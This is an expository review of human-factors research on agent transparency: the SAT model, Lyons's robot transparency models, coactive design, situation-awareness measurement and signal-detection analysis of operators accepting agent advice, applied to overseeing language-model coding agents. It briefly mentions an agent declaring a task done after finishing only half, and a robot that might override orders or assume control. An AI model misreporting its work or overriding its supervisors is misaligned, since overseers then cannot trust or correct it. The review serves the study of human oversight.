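# Situation-Awareness-Based Transparency Models and Language-Model Agents

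## What does a person supervising an autonomous agent need to know?

Agent transparency is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The report, written for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, dealt with robots and unmanned vehicles. It introduced the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, the best-known account of what such an interface should show. The same problem now arises in ordinary computer work, because people give long tasks to software agents built on language models and come back later to see what happened.

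*Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives the example of someone building a worksheet generator who asks a coding agent to keep line breaks in both the on-screen preview and the exported PDF, then leaves for a meeting. An hour later there is a message that the work is done, but the agent has fixed only the preview. Before the builder can give a sensible next instruction, she has to remember what she asked for and discover that half of it is missing, which is harder than finding the agent's window again.

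That builder is hypothetical, but working programmers report the same problem. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once. When one of them returned to the first window, they could neither remember nor find what they had told the agent to do there. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, lost a whole feature that he knew had existed the day before. He eventually recovered it from the agent's session logs.

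While the person is away, a language-model agent works in a loop. A language model reads the task, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool (opening a file, say, or running a test), reads the result and chooses again, until it has a reply for the user. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent as a loop that takes the user's input and has the model generate either a tool call or a response. The interface shows the user a record of the run, called the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for the planned steps, the descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, the summaries, the citations and the screenshots that such systems display. In Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent studied in that paper, a user can read the plan, open any step to see its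 actions, and click an action to see a screenshot of the browser at that moment.

So the builder's answer is probably somewhere in the trace, but it is hard to extract. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reads about five. *Calm Agent* (2026) notes that a task may run for minutes or hours while its user attends to it for a few seconds. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten said they often watched a run to catch mistakes, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the traces illegible. One without a technical background had given up on evaluating the agent's work and said, "I basically trust it."

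### Three levels of situation awareness

The builder lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. In the theory Mica Endsley published in 1995, this is a person's knowledge of the state of a changing environment. Chen and colleagues summarise its three levels as perception of the basic elements, comprehension of what they mean together, and projection of what will happen in the near future.

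In the worksheet case, perception means knowing that the agent has stopped, that it edited the preview code and that it left the export code alone. Comprehension means comparing those facts with the original request and seeing that half the job remains, whatever the agent claims in its closing message. Projection means seeing that the next teacher who exports a worksheet will get a PDF without its line breaks. In Endsley's model, each level depends on the one before, and a person can easily have perception without the other two. The builder might read the full list of changed files and still not notice that the export code is missing from it.

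Even perception can fail when the display is bad. Hapuarachchi and Edwards admit that a status label in their software still showed "working" after the agent had finished.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies Endsley's levels directly to people who oversee long-running agents. In one example, an agent drops incomplete records during a data analysis. This may be reasonable, but it changes which population the results describe. A user who notices only that some rows are gone has not yet understood what their removal means for the results.

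Endsley's concept of situation awareness concerns the person supervising the system, but AI researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is running in a test or in real use. A model could have a great deal of this knowledge while its supervisor knows almost nothing about the task, and the reverse is also possible.

### Why automation erodes awareness

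The builder lost track because she left the room, but people also lose track while sitting in front of the machine. Someone who watches a system do a task, instead of doing it, gradually loses their sense of where the task stands, and then performs badly when they suddenly have to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an automation conundrum in which operators' awareness falls as a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, and so does the chance that they will be able to take manual control when they need to. If a system almost never fails, checking it rarely reveals a problem, so attention drifts to other work. People also remember choices they make better than choices they watch someone else make. When the rare failure comes, the supervisor has stopped looking and has no up-to-date knowledge of the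 situation. Chen and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where the person misses a problem because the automation raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the person follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong.

A meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that as the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved (average rank correlation of 0.51), but performance after a breakdown got worse (−0.34). Situation awareness also declined, though less consistently (−0.29). These declines were most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

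Language-model agents are beyond that boundary because they choose actions. Their users also seem to delegate more as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with the company's models and coding agent. Experienced users moved towards approving actions automatically, and the longest sessions ran for more than forty minutes without intervention. Yet the same users interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They had switched from checking every step to intervening when needed, rather than simply becoming complacent. This is a sensible way to supervise if they notice when they are needed, but the out-of-the-loop problem is a reason to doubt that they always will.

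### Trust, misuse and disuse

Noticing matters because the supervisor has to decide whether to go along with the agent or overrule it. That decision is about advice if the system makes recommendations, and about the work handed back, such as the builder's half-finished fix, if the system acts. Chen and colleagues classify the outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling signals from noise.

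| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Hit (proper use) | Miss (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection (proper disuse) |

Too much trust leads people to accept wrong advice, which is called misuse, and too little leads them to reject correct advice, which is called disuse. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. A transparent interface is meant to help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that this does not mean raising trust. A display that shows an agent is unreliable should make people trust it less.

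A supervisor's overall success rate can hide a failure to catch the agent's mistakes. If an agent is right nine times in ten and its supervisor accepts everything, the supervisor is also right 90% of the time but adds nothing. They have a perfect score on hits (accepting correct advice) and no correct rejections (rejecting wrong advice). Experimenters therefore count hits and correct rejections separately, or compute a person's sensitivity (how well they tell correct advice from wrong) separately from their bias (how inclined they are to agree whatever the advice).

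People can misuse an agent without realizing it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to have Magentic-UI add a pizza to an online cart. One participant, who had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, although the browser, visible beside the log the whole time, showed two.

The four cells leave out a case that Chen and colleagues list, in which the operator rightly overrides the automation but then makes the wrong correction. The builder could notice that the export fix is missing and still give an instruction that breaks the preview, because repairing bad work takes more understanding than rejecting it.

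### Measuring workload and awareness

Showing people more gives them more to read, so experiments on transparency usually measure workload, the mental effort a task demands, as well as awareness. The standard measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just done on separate scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Some researchers also use eye tracking, reasoning that people look longer at a display when they have more to process.

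Both measures need interpretation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 transparency experiments and describes one in which NASA-TLX workload scores rose mainly because of the physical demand scale. The participants only had more text to read, and the experimenters guessed that they had experienced the extra reading as physical effort. Longer looks may mean that a display takes more effort to understand, or that it holds something worth reading.

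Situation awareness tends to fall as workload rises, but neither can be used to measure the other. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in an inspection task using unmanned vehicles. A display could in principle break that link, for instance by doing some of the operator's reasoning for them.

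The best-tested way to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments and asks the participant what is going on, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with those of experts who know the full situation. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that SAGAT detected the differences expected from theory in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as its designers intended. However, someone must write new questions for every task, reviewers disagree about whether the freezes disturb performance, and most real work cannot be paused to ask the questions.

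The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to administer than question-based measures because people rate their own awareness after the task, but someone who has missed something doesn't know they have missed it. Most studies that compared SART with question-based measures found no significant correlation between them. SART scores do correlate with NASA-TLX scores, and self-rated awareness correlates with confidence. The outcome of the task can also affect the ratings, so a person who succeeded by luck may rate their awareness highly. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes one study that recorded both how accurately people answered questions about the situation and how confident they were in their answers. SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. One study is weak evidence alone, but its result is consistent with the other findings, and SART seems to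 measure how well-informed people feel more than how well-informed they are.

Eye tracking can also measure awareness, mainly perception, since it records where people look rather than whether they understand what they see. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, only four found a significant correlation.

Some critics object that the concept of situation awareness invites circular explanation, in which an operator's error is blamed on lost awareness and the error itself is the evidence for that loss. The best reply is to ask operators direct questions, because their answers can be right or wrong regardless of what they do next. The objection partly applies to the meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which counted some operator errors as signs of lost awareness. Critics have also complained that a favourable analysis of how well awareness scores predict performance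 included only the significant positive correlations, which made a good result inevitable.

An experiment's result can depend on how it measures situation awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment that used both SAGAT and SART to evaluate the same transparent display. SAGAT showed an improvement in awareness, but SART, a questionnaire, showed none. A team that had used only SART would have concluded that the display did not improve awareness.

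## What does the SAT model ask an agent to show, and how do its rivals differ?

An experiment's result also depends on what information the experimenters display, and in this field they have mostly used the SAT model to choose it. Chen and colleagues based the model on three older ideas. Its three levels come from one of these, Endsley's theory of situation awareness: Level 1 information should help a person perceive what an agent is doing, Level 2 should help them comprehend why, and Level 3 should help them project what will follow. But the SAT levels describe what an interface displays rather than what a person knows, as Endsley's do, so a person can be shown all three kinds of information and take in none of it.

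The second source is Rao and Georgeff's (1995) beliefs-desires-intentions account of agents. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) explains that beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. Suppose a supply robot's map records a blocked road (a belief), its goals include reaching the squad and saving battery (desires), and it has settled on a detour (an intention). A person who sees only the detour can't see the belief and goals behind it. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes the SAT model as placing desires and intentions at Level 1 and beliefs at Level 2.

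The third source is research on trust by Lee and See, who argued in 2004 that trust in a machine depends on its purpose, process and performance. An unmanned vehicle's purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process is how its algorithm works, such as whether it only watches an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. Its performance includes facts such as poor reliability in one kind of terrain. Lee later proposed that a display should show all three, and their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

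### What each level contains

Chen and colleagues specified the levels for two military projects, both still in development in 2014. The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) is a small ground robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. Researchers later simulated it carrying the soldiers' supplies in experiments. IMPACT is a planner that lets one operator supervise many unmanned vehicles of different kinds. The operator or the system picks a "play", a ready-made template for a manoeuvre, and the software works out which vehicles should go where.

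Level 1 is the "what", meaning the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions, including its progress so far. The ASM breaks a soldier's instruction into steps, shows them and reports which ones it has completed. The soldier can see whether the steps match what they meant before the robot has gone far, and if they do, only has to monitor. For IMPACT, Level 1 includes each vehicle's basic route, fuel, speed, altitude and role in the plan.

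Level 2 shows the agent's reasoning and the constraints and affordances it considered. An affordance here is a feature of the surroundings that helps the robot. The ASM overlaid icons for needs, hazards and affordances on a satellite map of possible routes. A blue icon with a cell tower means the robot lacks information about signal strength, a hazard icon might mark rough ground where it could overheat, and a green eye marks a place with a clear line of sight. A soldier who wonders why the robot is taking a longer route can check the shorter one for hazards.

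Level 2 information in IMPACT mainly has to explain the choice of vehicles. The closest vehicle to a target may lack the right sensors, so a plan that sends a more distant one can look like a mistake. Chen and colleagues adopted a proposal to draw vehicles larger the sooner they could arrive, and to use each icon's opacity to show how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator could then quickly see why the plan passed over the closest vehicle.

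Level 3 covers predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, the uncertainty in those predictions, and the agent's limitations, such as its reliability. For IMPACT, this means the time needed to finish the play, the probability that it will achieve its goals, and how far the inputs can be trusted. The proposed display has a timeline with a row for each vehicle, wide margins around a projected path when its execution is uncertain, and a colour code for the reliability of each factor behind the plan. For instance, an old weather report might make some plan options outdated.

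Uncertainty is the hardest part to display, because people read probabilities badly. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it moves the odds from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1 and cuts the chance of failure to a fifth of what it was. People also take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses than when the same choice is described in terms of gains. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend ranges or graphics over bare numbers and, in military settings, showing the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. That advice is sensible, but it implies that a Level 3 display can influence the operator's decision through its framing even when everything it states is true.

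Graphics that show uncertainty can work without numbers beside them. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether an icon stood for something hostile (a skull and crossbones) or friendly (a dove). The icons were degraded to show uncertainty, and people who saw only the degraded icons did better than those who also saw the probabilities.

### Skipped levels, lower trust and extra work

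The SAT levels are kinds of information, so they need not build on one another as Endsley's stages of understanding do. Chen and colleagues argue that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action (Level 1) and its projected outcome (Level 3) to make a good enough decision. For example, a soldier under fire can act once told that the robot is moving behind a wall and has enough battery to get there, without learning how it weighed the alternatives.

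Later experiments have mostly not tested this possibility. All five studies that Bhaskara reviewed used cumulative displays, which started with basic information, then added reasons, then added something more. None showed predictions without reasons, so their results don't show whether Levels 1 and 3 alone would have been enough.

The model also aims to match people's trust to the agent's reliability, not to increase trust. An experiment in which trust went up therefore shows little unless we know how reliable the agent was. Yet four years later, some of the same researchers reviewed their work in Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, and listed increases in self-reported trust among the good results.

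They also claimed that telling people when an agent is uncertain can increase their trust in a less reliable agent, because they come to trust its assessment of its own limits. This is consistent with the 2014 position if trust in a recommendation is separate from trust in the agent's warnings. An operator might rightly reject a recommended route and still believe the warning attached to it. A questionnaire that measures only overall trust in the agent cannot distinguish the two.

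Chen and colleagues expected the extra reading to increase workload, and they asked other researchers to investigate the effect. They also suggested ways to offset it. The display can make calculations for the operator, such as a plan's chance of success. It can also combine several facts in one picture. A menu of vehicle specifications adds work because the operator has to remember each value after the menu closes, whereas the size of an icon stays in view. Several experiments have found no rise in workload, but this may be due to a good layout, and the result may not hold for a display that presents the same facts as a long text.

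### The two-way version of 2018

In the 2014 model, the agent reports and the human reads. By 2018, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues thought this was too static for agents that learn and replan alongside people. Their Dynamic SAT model adds links between the levels and a channel from the human back to the agent.

They explain the links with an imaginary vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign. When it chooses the tree first, its predictions change because it now expects to reach the tree and not the sign. Its reasoning also changes because only the constraints on the way to the tree now matter. If it meets an obstruction, its predicted outcome changes again. In these feed-forward loops, plans affect reasons and predictions, and reasons affect predictions.

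Feedback loops run the other way. After reaching the tree, the vehicle uses what it has learned about the obstruction to choose a clear route to the sign. On the way, it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so it has to replan, and its new goal of getting out of the mud starts the feed-forward loops again.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues call the levels "independent" in one part of the paper and "interrelated" in another. Both descriptions can be right, because a designer can display one level without the others, but a change in one level inside the agent tends to change the rest. A screen that updated the plan but kept the old reasons would be worse than one that gave no reasons.

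The channel back to the agent lets a person comment on the plan, question the reasoning or correct the predicted outcome at any time. Suppose an agent explains that it planned around three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant. The operator can tell the agent to drop that constraint and plan again. This example is the best argument against skipping Level 2, because an operator who saw only the plan and its predicted result might never learn that the agent had planned around an unimportant constraint.

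The agent should show what it has understood about the people. Cha and colleagues describe an ASM experiment in which the simulated robot sometimes misread its squad. The soldiers got down to crawl under an obstacle, and the robot responded as though they were taking cover from gunfire. If the display includes the robot's interpretation of the squad's actions, a soldier could spot this kind of mistake.

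Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues had little evidence for the two-way model when they proposed it. None of the three research programmes they reviewed had yet tested whether people do better when they can correct the agent's reasoning. They cite a flight-planning study in which 36% of the participants who saw the system's poor recommendation before exploring on their own chose it. That is a good reason to worry about recommendations, but it doesn't show that a conversation with the system would have helped. They also suggested adding a chat box to the IMPACT simulation, but warned that this would require either extensive operator training or an agent that was good at understanding ordinary language. Language models now largely meet the second condition.

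### Lyons: the robot, the task and the person

The idea that an agent should report on its human partner predates the Dynamic SAT model. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) divides transparency into robot-to-human transparency, which covers what a robot should convey about itself and its world, and robot-of-human transparency, which covers what it should convey about the human.

The robot-to-human half has four parts, which Lyons calls models. The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the general principles it acts on, including whether and when it might override a human order. The task model covers the robot's current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. The analytical model covers how the robot reaches decisions, and the environment model covers its information about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

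Lyons illustrates some of these with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense to an operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault to one who believes the robot is returning to base. The analytical model matters when something the robot depends on has failed. For example, an operator who knows that the robot combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over more of the navigation after learning that someone has compromised the sensors.

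The robot-of-human half consists of a teamwork model and a human state model. In the teamwork model, the robot shows how it understands the division of tasks between itself and the human, and how autonomously it is currently operating. In the human state model, it shows what it has detected about the person's workload, emotions and fatigue. It might then suggest taking on more of the work, or even assume control if fatigue made the person unsafe. This requires the robot to monitor its supervisor as well as display information.

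Much of the first half of Lyons's scheme resembles the SAT model, with the task model close to Level 1 and the analytical model close to Level 2. But Lyons has no separate model for prediction. The known weaknesses that Chen and colleagues list under Level 3, such as sensors that work poorly in mountains, belong in Lyons's task model as facts about the robot's capabilities. The SAT model covers little of Lyons's intentional model. Chen and colleagues borrowed the word "purpose" from Lee, but in Level 1 they use it only for the agent's current goal. An operator could have a full SAT display and still not know that the robot can overrule them.

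Lyons also points out that training can provide transparency, as well as the display. People can learn in training what a robot is for and how it reaches decisions, so that this does not have to be explained on the display during a mission. Lyons therefore advises caution about experiments in which novices use a robot briefly, since people who understand it deeply might judge and rely on it quite differently. That caution applies to the IMPACT experiments, whose participants were college students.

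### Coactive design: start from who needs whom

Chen and colleagues and Lyons start with categories of information, whereas Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start with the work and ask how each party depends on the other to do it. They define interdependence as the relationships that people and machines use to manage these dependencies. Some dependencies are hard, as when a robot needs help to lift an object. Others are soft, as when a teammate chooses to mention that it has started to rain. They suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

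From these relationships they derive three requirements:

- Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the team, task and environment, visible to the others.
- Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the others to rely on its actions when they plan their own.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the others do, through orders, suggestions or warnings, and can accept such influence in return.

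To apply the method, a designer splits the job into small tasks, lists what each one requires, and colours a table to show who can do each task and who could help. Suppose a robot has to fetch a coffee mug but does not always recognise one. The designer would mark the robot as less than fully reliable at recognising mugs and a person as able to improve its reliability. The designer could then decide that the robot should show which object it has identified as the mug, and that the person should be able to correct it. If nobody could help with a task, there would be much less reason to display its details.

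This gives coactive design a rule for leaving information out. Johnson and colleagues say the aim is sufficient observability, predictability and directability, not the most or the least possible, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The SAT model identifies the kinds of information a designer could show, but it gives no rule for choosing which facts about fuel or weather are worth the space. The coactive method is laborious, though, because the designer has to repeat the analysis for every job and every team.

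Directability is the other large difference. Chen and colleagues (2014) listed it among the qualities that other researchers had attributed to transparent automation, but none of their three levels requires it, so an agent could explain itself perfectly and still offer no way to change its course. The Dynamic SAT model of 2018 largely closed this gap.

### Seeing into a machine and seeing through it

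All these frameworks assume that transparency means seeing into a machine. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, point out that engineers who work on remote control or computer networks use the word in nearly the opposite sense. They call a technology transparent when people can forget it is there and see through it to the task. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, find a similar ambiguity in debates about AI. To avoid the confusion, Skraaning and colleagues propose reviving an older word, "apparency", for the quality of being visible to the operator.

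They illustrate the stakes with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. This made pilots more likely to climb too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the aircraft to fly like the older models, so it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS worked in the background during manual flight. With the Federal Aviation Administration's approval, Boeing left it out of the crew manual and the transition training.

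In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor reported a steep climb that was not happening, and MCAS pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS never to need human attention, but the pilots were the backup when it failed. To stop it, they would have had to adjust the aircraft's stabiliser by hand, yet they had no way to tell what the system was doing or why.

Skraaning and colleagues leave open which features of a problem should decide whether a system shows its inner workings or hides them. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects for lost traction during braking and steering, and it saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid would gain nothing from an explanation of its actions. Showing the inner workings of everything can also overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. The MAX case suggests that a designer can safely hide a system only if nobody will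 ever have to step in when it fails.

They also describe an intermediate approach, the "translucent box", which gives people useful but limited insight into a system too complex to show in full. They class the SAT model, Lyons's model and coactive design as "glass box" approaches, and found no established framework for translucent-box approaches.

### What counts as Level 3?

The SAT model is the most widely used of these frameworks, but the people who use it disagree about what belongs at each level, most clearly about uncertainty. Chen and colleagues put uncertainty in Level 3 with the predictions, which Cha and colleagues acknowledge goes beyond Endsley's original idea. However, an agent can show a prediction without showing how uncertain it is, and experimenters have handled the two in several ways. The table covers the five studies in Bhaskara's review and an earlier ASM experiment that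 Cha and colleagues describe. RoboLeader, one of the agents in the table, recommends route changes to the operator of a convoy.

| Experiment | What the fuller displays added after the agent's reasons |
|---|---|
| IMPACT, first experiment | Uncertainty about an outcome, such as how fog will affect speed |
| IMPACT, second experiment | Predicted success of each plan; then, in a separate condition, uncertainty |
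| ASM, first year | Predicted loss of resources and uncertainty, together |
| ASM, second year | Predicted outcome; then, in a separate condition, uncertainty |
| Route planning for a team of soldiers | Effect of each route on the resources used over the whole mission |
| RoboLeader | The time at which the agent had received its information |

The IMPACT and ASM teams both merged prediction with uncertainty at first and later separated them. Cha and colleagues say that merging them in the ASM's first year may have hidden differences between their effects. The RoboLeader experimenters studied only the agent's reasoning and did not claim to test Level 3. But Bhaskara needed common labels for studies that had used different ones, and so had to class RoboLeader's fullest display as "high transparency", alongside displays that contained forecasts.

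The age of a piece of information isn't consistently assigned to one level either. In RoboLeader, it counted as part of the reasoning, which is Level 2. In the 2014 design for IMPACT, the old weather report belongs to Level 3 because it limits how much the operator should believe the plan. But in the same document's design for the ASM, the robot's notice that it is missing information belongs to Level 2. Chen and colleagues also list "history of past performance" under both levels.

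Plans can also fall under different levels. A proposed route is normally Level 1, since it states what the agent intends to do. But when Chen and colleagues describe how IMPACT should handle a vehicle that has lost contact, they put the path it will take once contact returns under Level 2. A path drawn with wide margins to show that the vehicle may stray from it is Level 3.

Some information changed level between experiments on the same robot. In the first ASM experiment, map icons for enemy fire, rough terrain and jammed communications appeared only from Level 2 upward, as constraints on the robot's reasoning. In the second, Level 1 included the robot's perception of its environment and the strongest current influence on its reasoning, though the latter seems to fit the definition of Level 2. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 therefore added less in the second experiment than the labels suggest.

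Some of this is unavoidable. The fuel in a tank, for example, is a state, a constraint and the basis of a forecast, and a good display may use one picture for all three. But it becomes a problem when comparing results. If a study reports that Level 3 improved people's decisions, readers have to check whether the participants saw a forecast, a warning that the forecast was uncertain, or both. Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies both within single interfaces and between interfaces from the laboratory that created the model, and they argue that these make the model hard to test.

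## Do people accept and reject an agent's advice more accurately when it shows more?

Many experiments on this question use a simplified version of IMPACT, the planner for unmanned vehicles. An agent recommends a plan, which is sometimes wrong, and the participant must accept or reject it.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, ran the first IMPACT experiment, with college students as the operators. Each mission went like this:

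1. The participant monitored the vehicles and received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered for the task.
2. The mission objective arrived, and the agent proposed Plan A, its first choice, and Plan B, its second.
3. The participant compared the plans on speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, took the messages into account, and picked one.

Choosing Plan A when it was right counted as a hit, and choosing Plan B when Plan A was wrong counted as a correct rejection. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Bhaskara notes that everything the agent displayed to support its recommendation was accurate. Participants could therefore catch a bad plan only by noticing that it conflicted with something they had read in the messages.

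Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, as text and as a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, by making a wedge or a vehicle icon see-through and adding a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Showing the agent's reasons raised the hit rate from about 76% to 87%, and adding uncertainty barely changed it (89%). The correct-rejection rate rose from about 55% to 67% with reasons, then to 81% with uncertainty. These gains are large, and they include catching wrong plans, which is the main reason to have a supervisor. But each person saw only three wrong plans per display, so one lucky or careless choice changed their correct-rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

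In their trust ratings, participants also scored the agent's ability to suggest decisions higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone, although the agent was right five times in eight with every display. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, distinguish trust as an attitude, which people report on a questionnaire, from trust as behaviour, which shows up as misuse and disuse. Both improved in this experiment, which makes them easy to confuse. Participants accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones, which is better evidence of calibrated trust than their higher ratings.

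Stowers and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a redesigned display that separated prediction from uncertainty. Even the simplest version included reasons. The fullest version also listed something the agent had no information about and the assumption it made instead. For instance, the agent might have no information about how long a search would take, and so assume that the missing man would be found quickly.

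Performance was again best with the fullest display. According to Barnes and colleagues, correct rejections improved most clearly, and hits followed the same trend. But Bhaskara notes that an early report of the study gave no statistics for the hit rates, so the study is weaker support than the first experiment.

The two published summaries of its trust ratings also differ in emphasis. Barnes and colleagues found no significant rise in trust when the display included uncertainty. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues write in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that fuller displays increased trust in the agent's ability to analyse information. That kind of trust had not changed in the first experiment.

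### Sensitivity and bias

A rise in hits may reflect better sensitivity or just a stronger bias towards agreeing. Signal detection theory has a formula for each:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the correct-rejection rate. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often. Bias, c, is negative for someone who leans towards agreeing.

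Applying the formulas to the average rates in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues gives a d′ of roughly 0.8 for the plan alone, 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty information. The corresponding bias values are −0.29, −0.34 and −0.17. So the reasons helped participants judge the advice better but changed their inclination to agree only slightly. The uncertainty information further improved their judgment and made them less inclined to agree.

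In most of the later experiments, showing more increases hits (accepting correct advice) but hardly changes correct rejections (rejecting wrong advice). Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are correct and 25 are wrong. With a sparse display, its supervisor accepts 80% of the correct ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. With a fuller display, the supervisor accepts 90% of the correct ones, but the rejection rate for wrong ones stays at 60%. The last column of the table shows what the same supervisor could achieve with the fuller display by being more sceptical.

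| | Sparse display | Fuller display | Fuller display, more sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 75) | 60 | 67.5 | 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 25) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 75 | 82.5 | 79 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.07 |

With the fuller display, accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5% and sensitivity rises from about 1.1 to 1.5, but ten bad plans go ahead with either display. A researcher could truthfully report that the fuller display improved decisions, even though it would not have helped a commander who was worried only about bad plans.

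The display did help the supervisor tell good advice from bad, though, and they used the improvement to accept more good advice. If they had only become more willing to accept advice, reaching 90% hits would have cut their correct rejections to about 43%, and 14 bad plans would have gone ahead.

Whether that was a mistake depends on what a bad plan costs. Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation is k times as bad as rejecting a correct one. In the standard model behind these formulas, the best bias is then

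c = ln(k × wrong ÷ correct) ÷ d′

where "wrong" and "correct" are the numbers of each kind of recommendation. If both mistakes are equally bad (k = 1), the best value with the fuller display is about −0.72, and the supervisor in the middle column should agree even more often. If accepting a bad plan is three times as bad, the best value is zero, and the sceptical supervisor is close to ideal. So a lean towards agreement is not over-reliance in itself, especially when most of the advice is good. It becomes over-reliance when bad plans are expensive.

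### More explanation from a more reliable agent

A group at the University of Western Australia has run several experiments with a simpler version of the task. A map shows two vehicles and their paths to a search area. Each vehicle is scored on travel time, how easily others could discover it, and fuel, and lower scores are better. Each score has a weight that depends on the mission, such as 80%, 10% and 10%. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic, which change a vehicle's score only if they lie on its path.

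Software called the Recommender does the calculations and proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant picks A or B and immediately learns whether the choice was right. Real operators may not get such immediate feedback. Participants cannot choose how much the display shows.

The Recommender makes mistakes by missing a relevant symbol or miscalculating its effect. If a storm should add 14 minutes to a journey, the Recommender might add 10, or none. The fullest displays include bar charts of the symbols it counted and the amounts it added or subtracted, so a participant can catch the mistake by comparing the charts with the map. The error is in the agent's own explanation, unlike in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, where the agent's reasons were accurate and the conflicting fact was elsewhere.

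Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether a fuller display could make up for an agent that was unreliable, or so reliable that people stopped checking it. They divided 193 participants into four groups, and each person completed 120 missions. The agent, called the Recommender, was 65% reliable for two groups and 90% reliable for the other two, though no participant learned the exact figure. All four groups saw the Recommender's final scores, but only one group at each level of reliability also saw how it had calculated them.

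Overall, the fuller display raised hits from 88% to 94%. With the simpler display, participants with the less reliable Recommender had fewer hits than those with the more reliable one, but this gap disappeared with the fuller display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency can prevent the disuse that unreliable automation causes.

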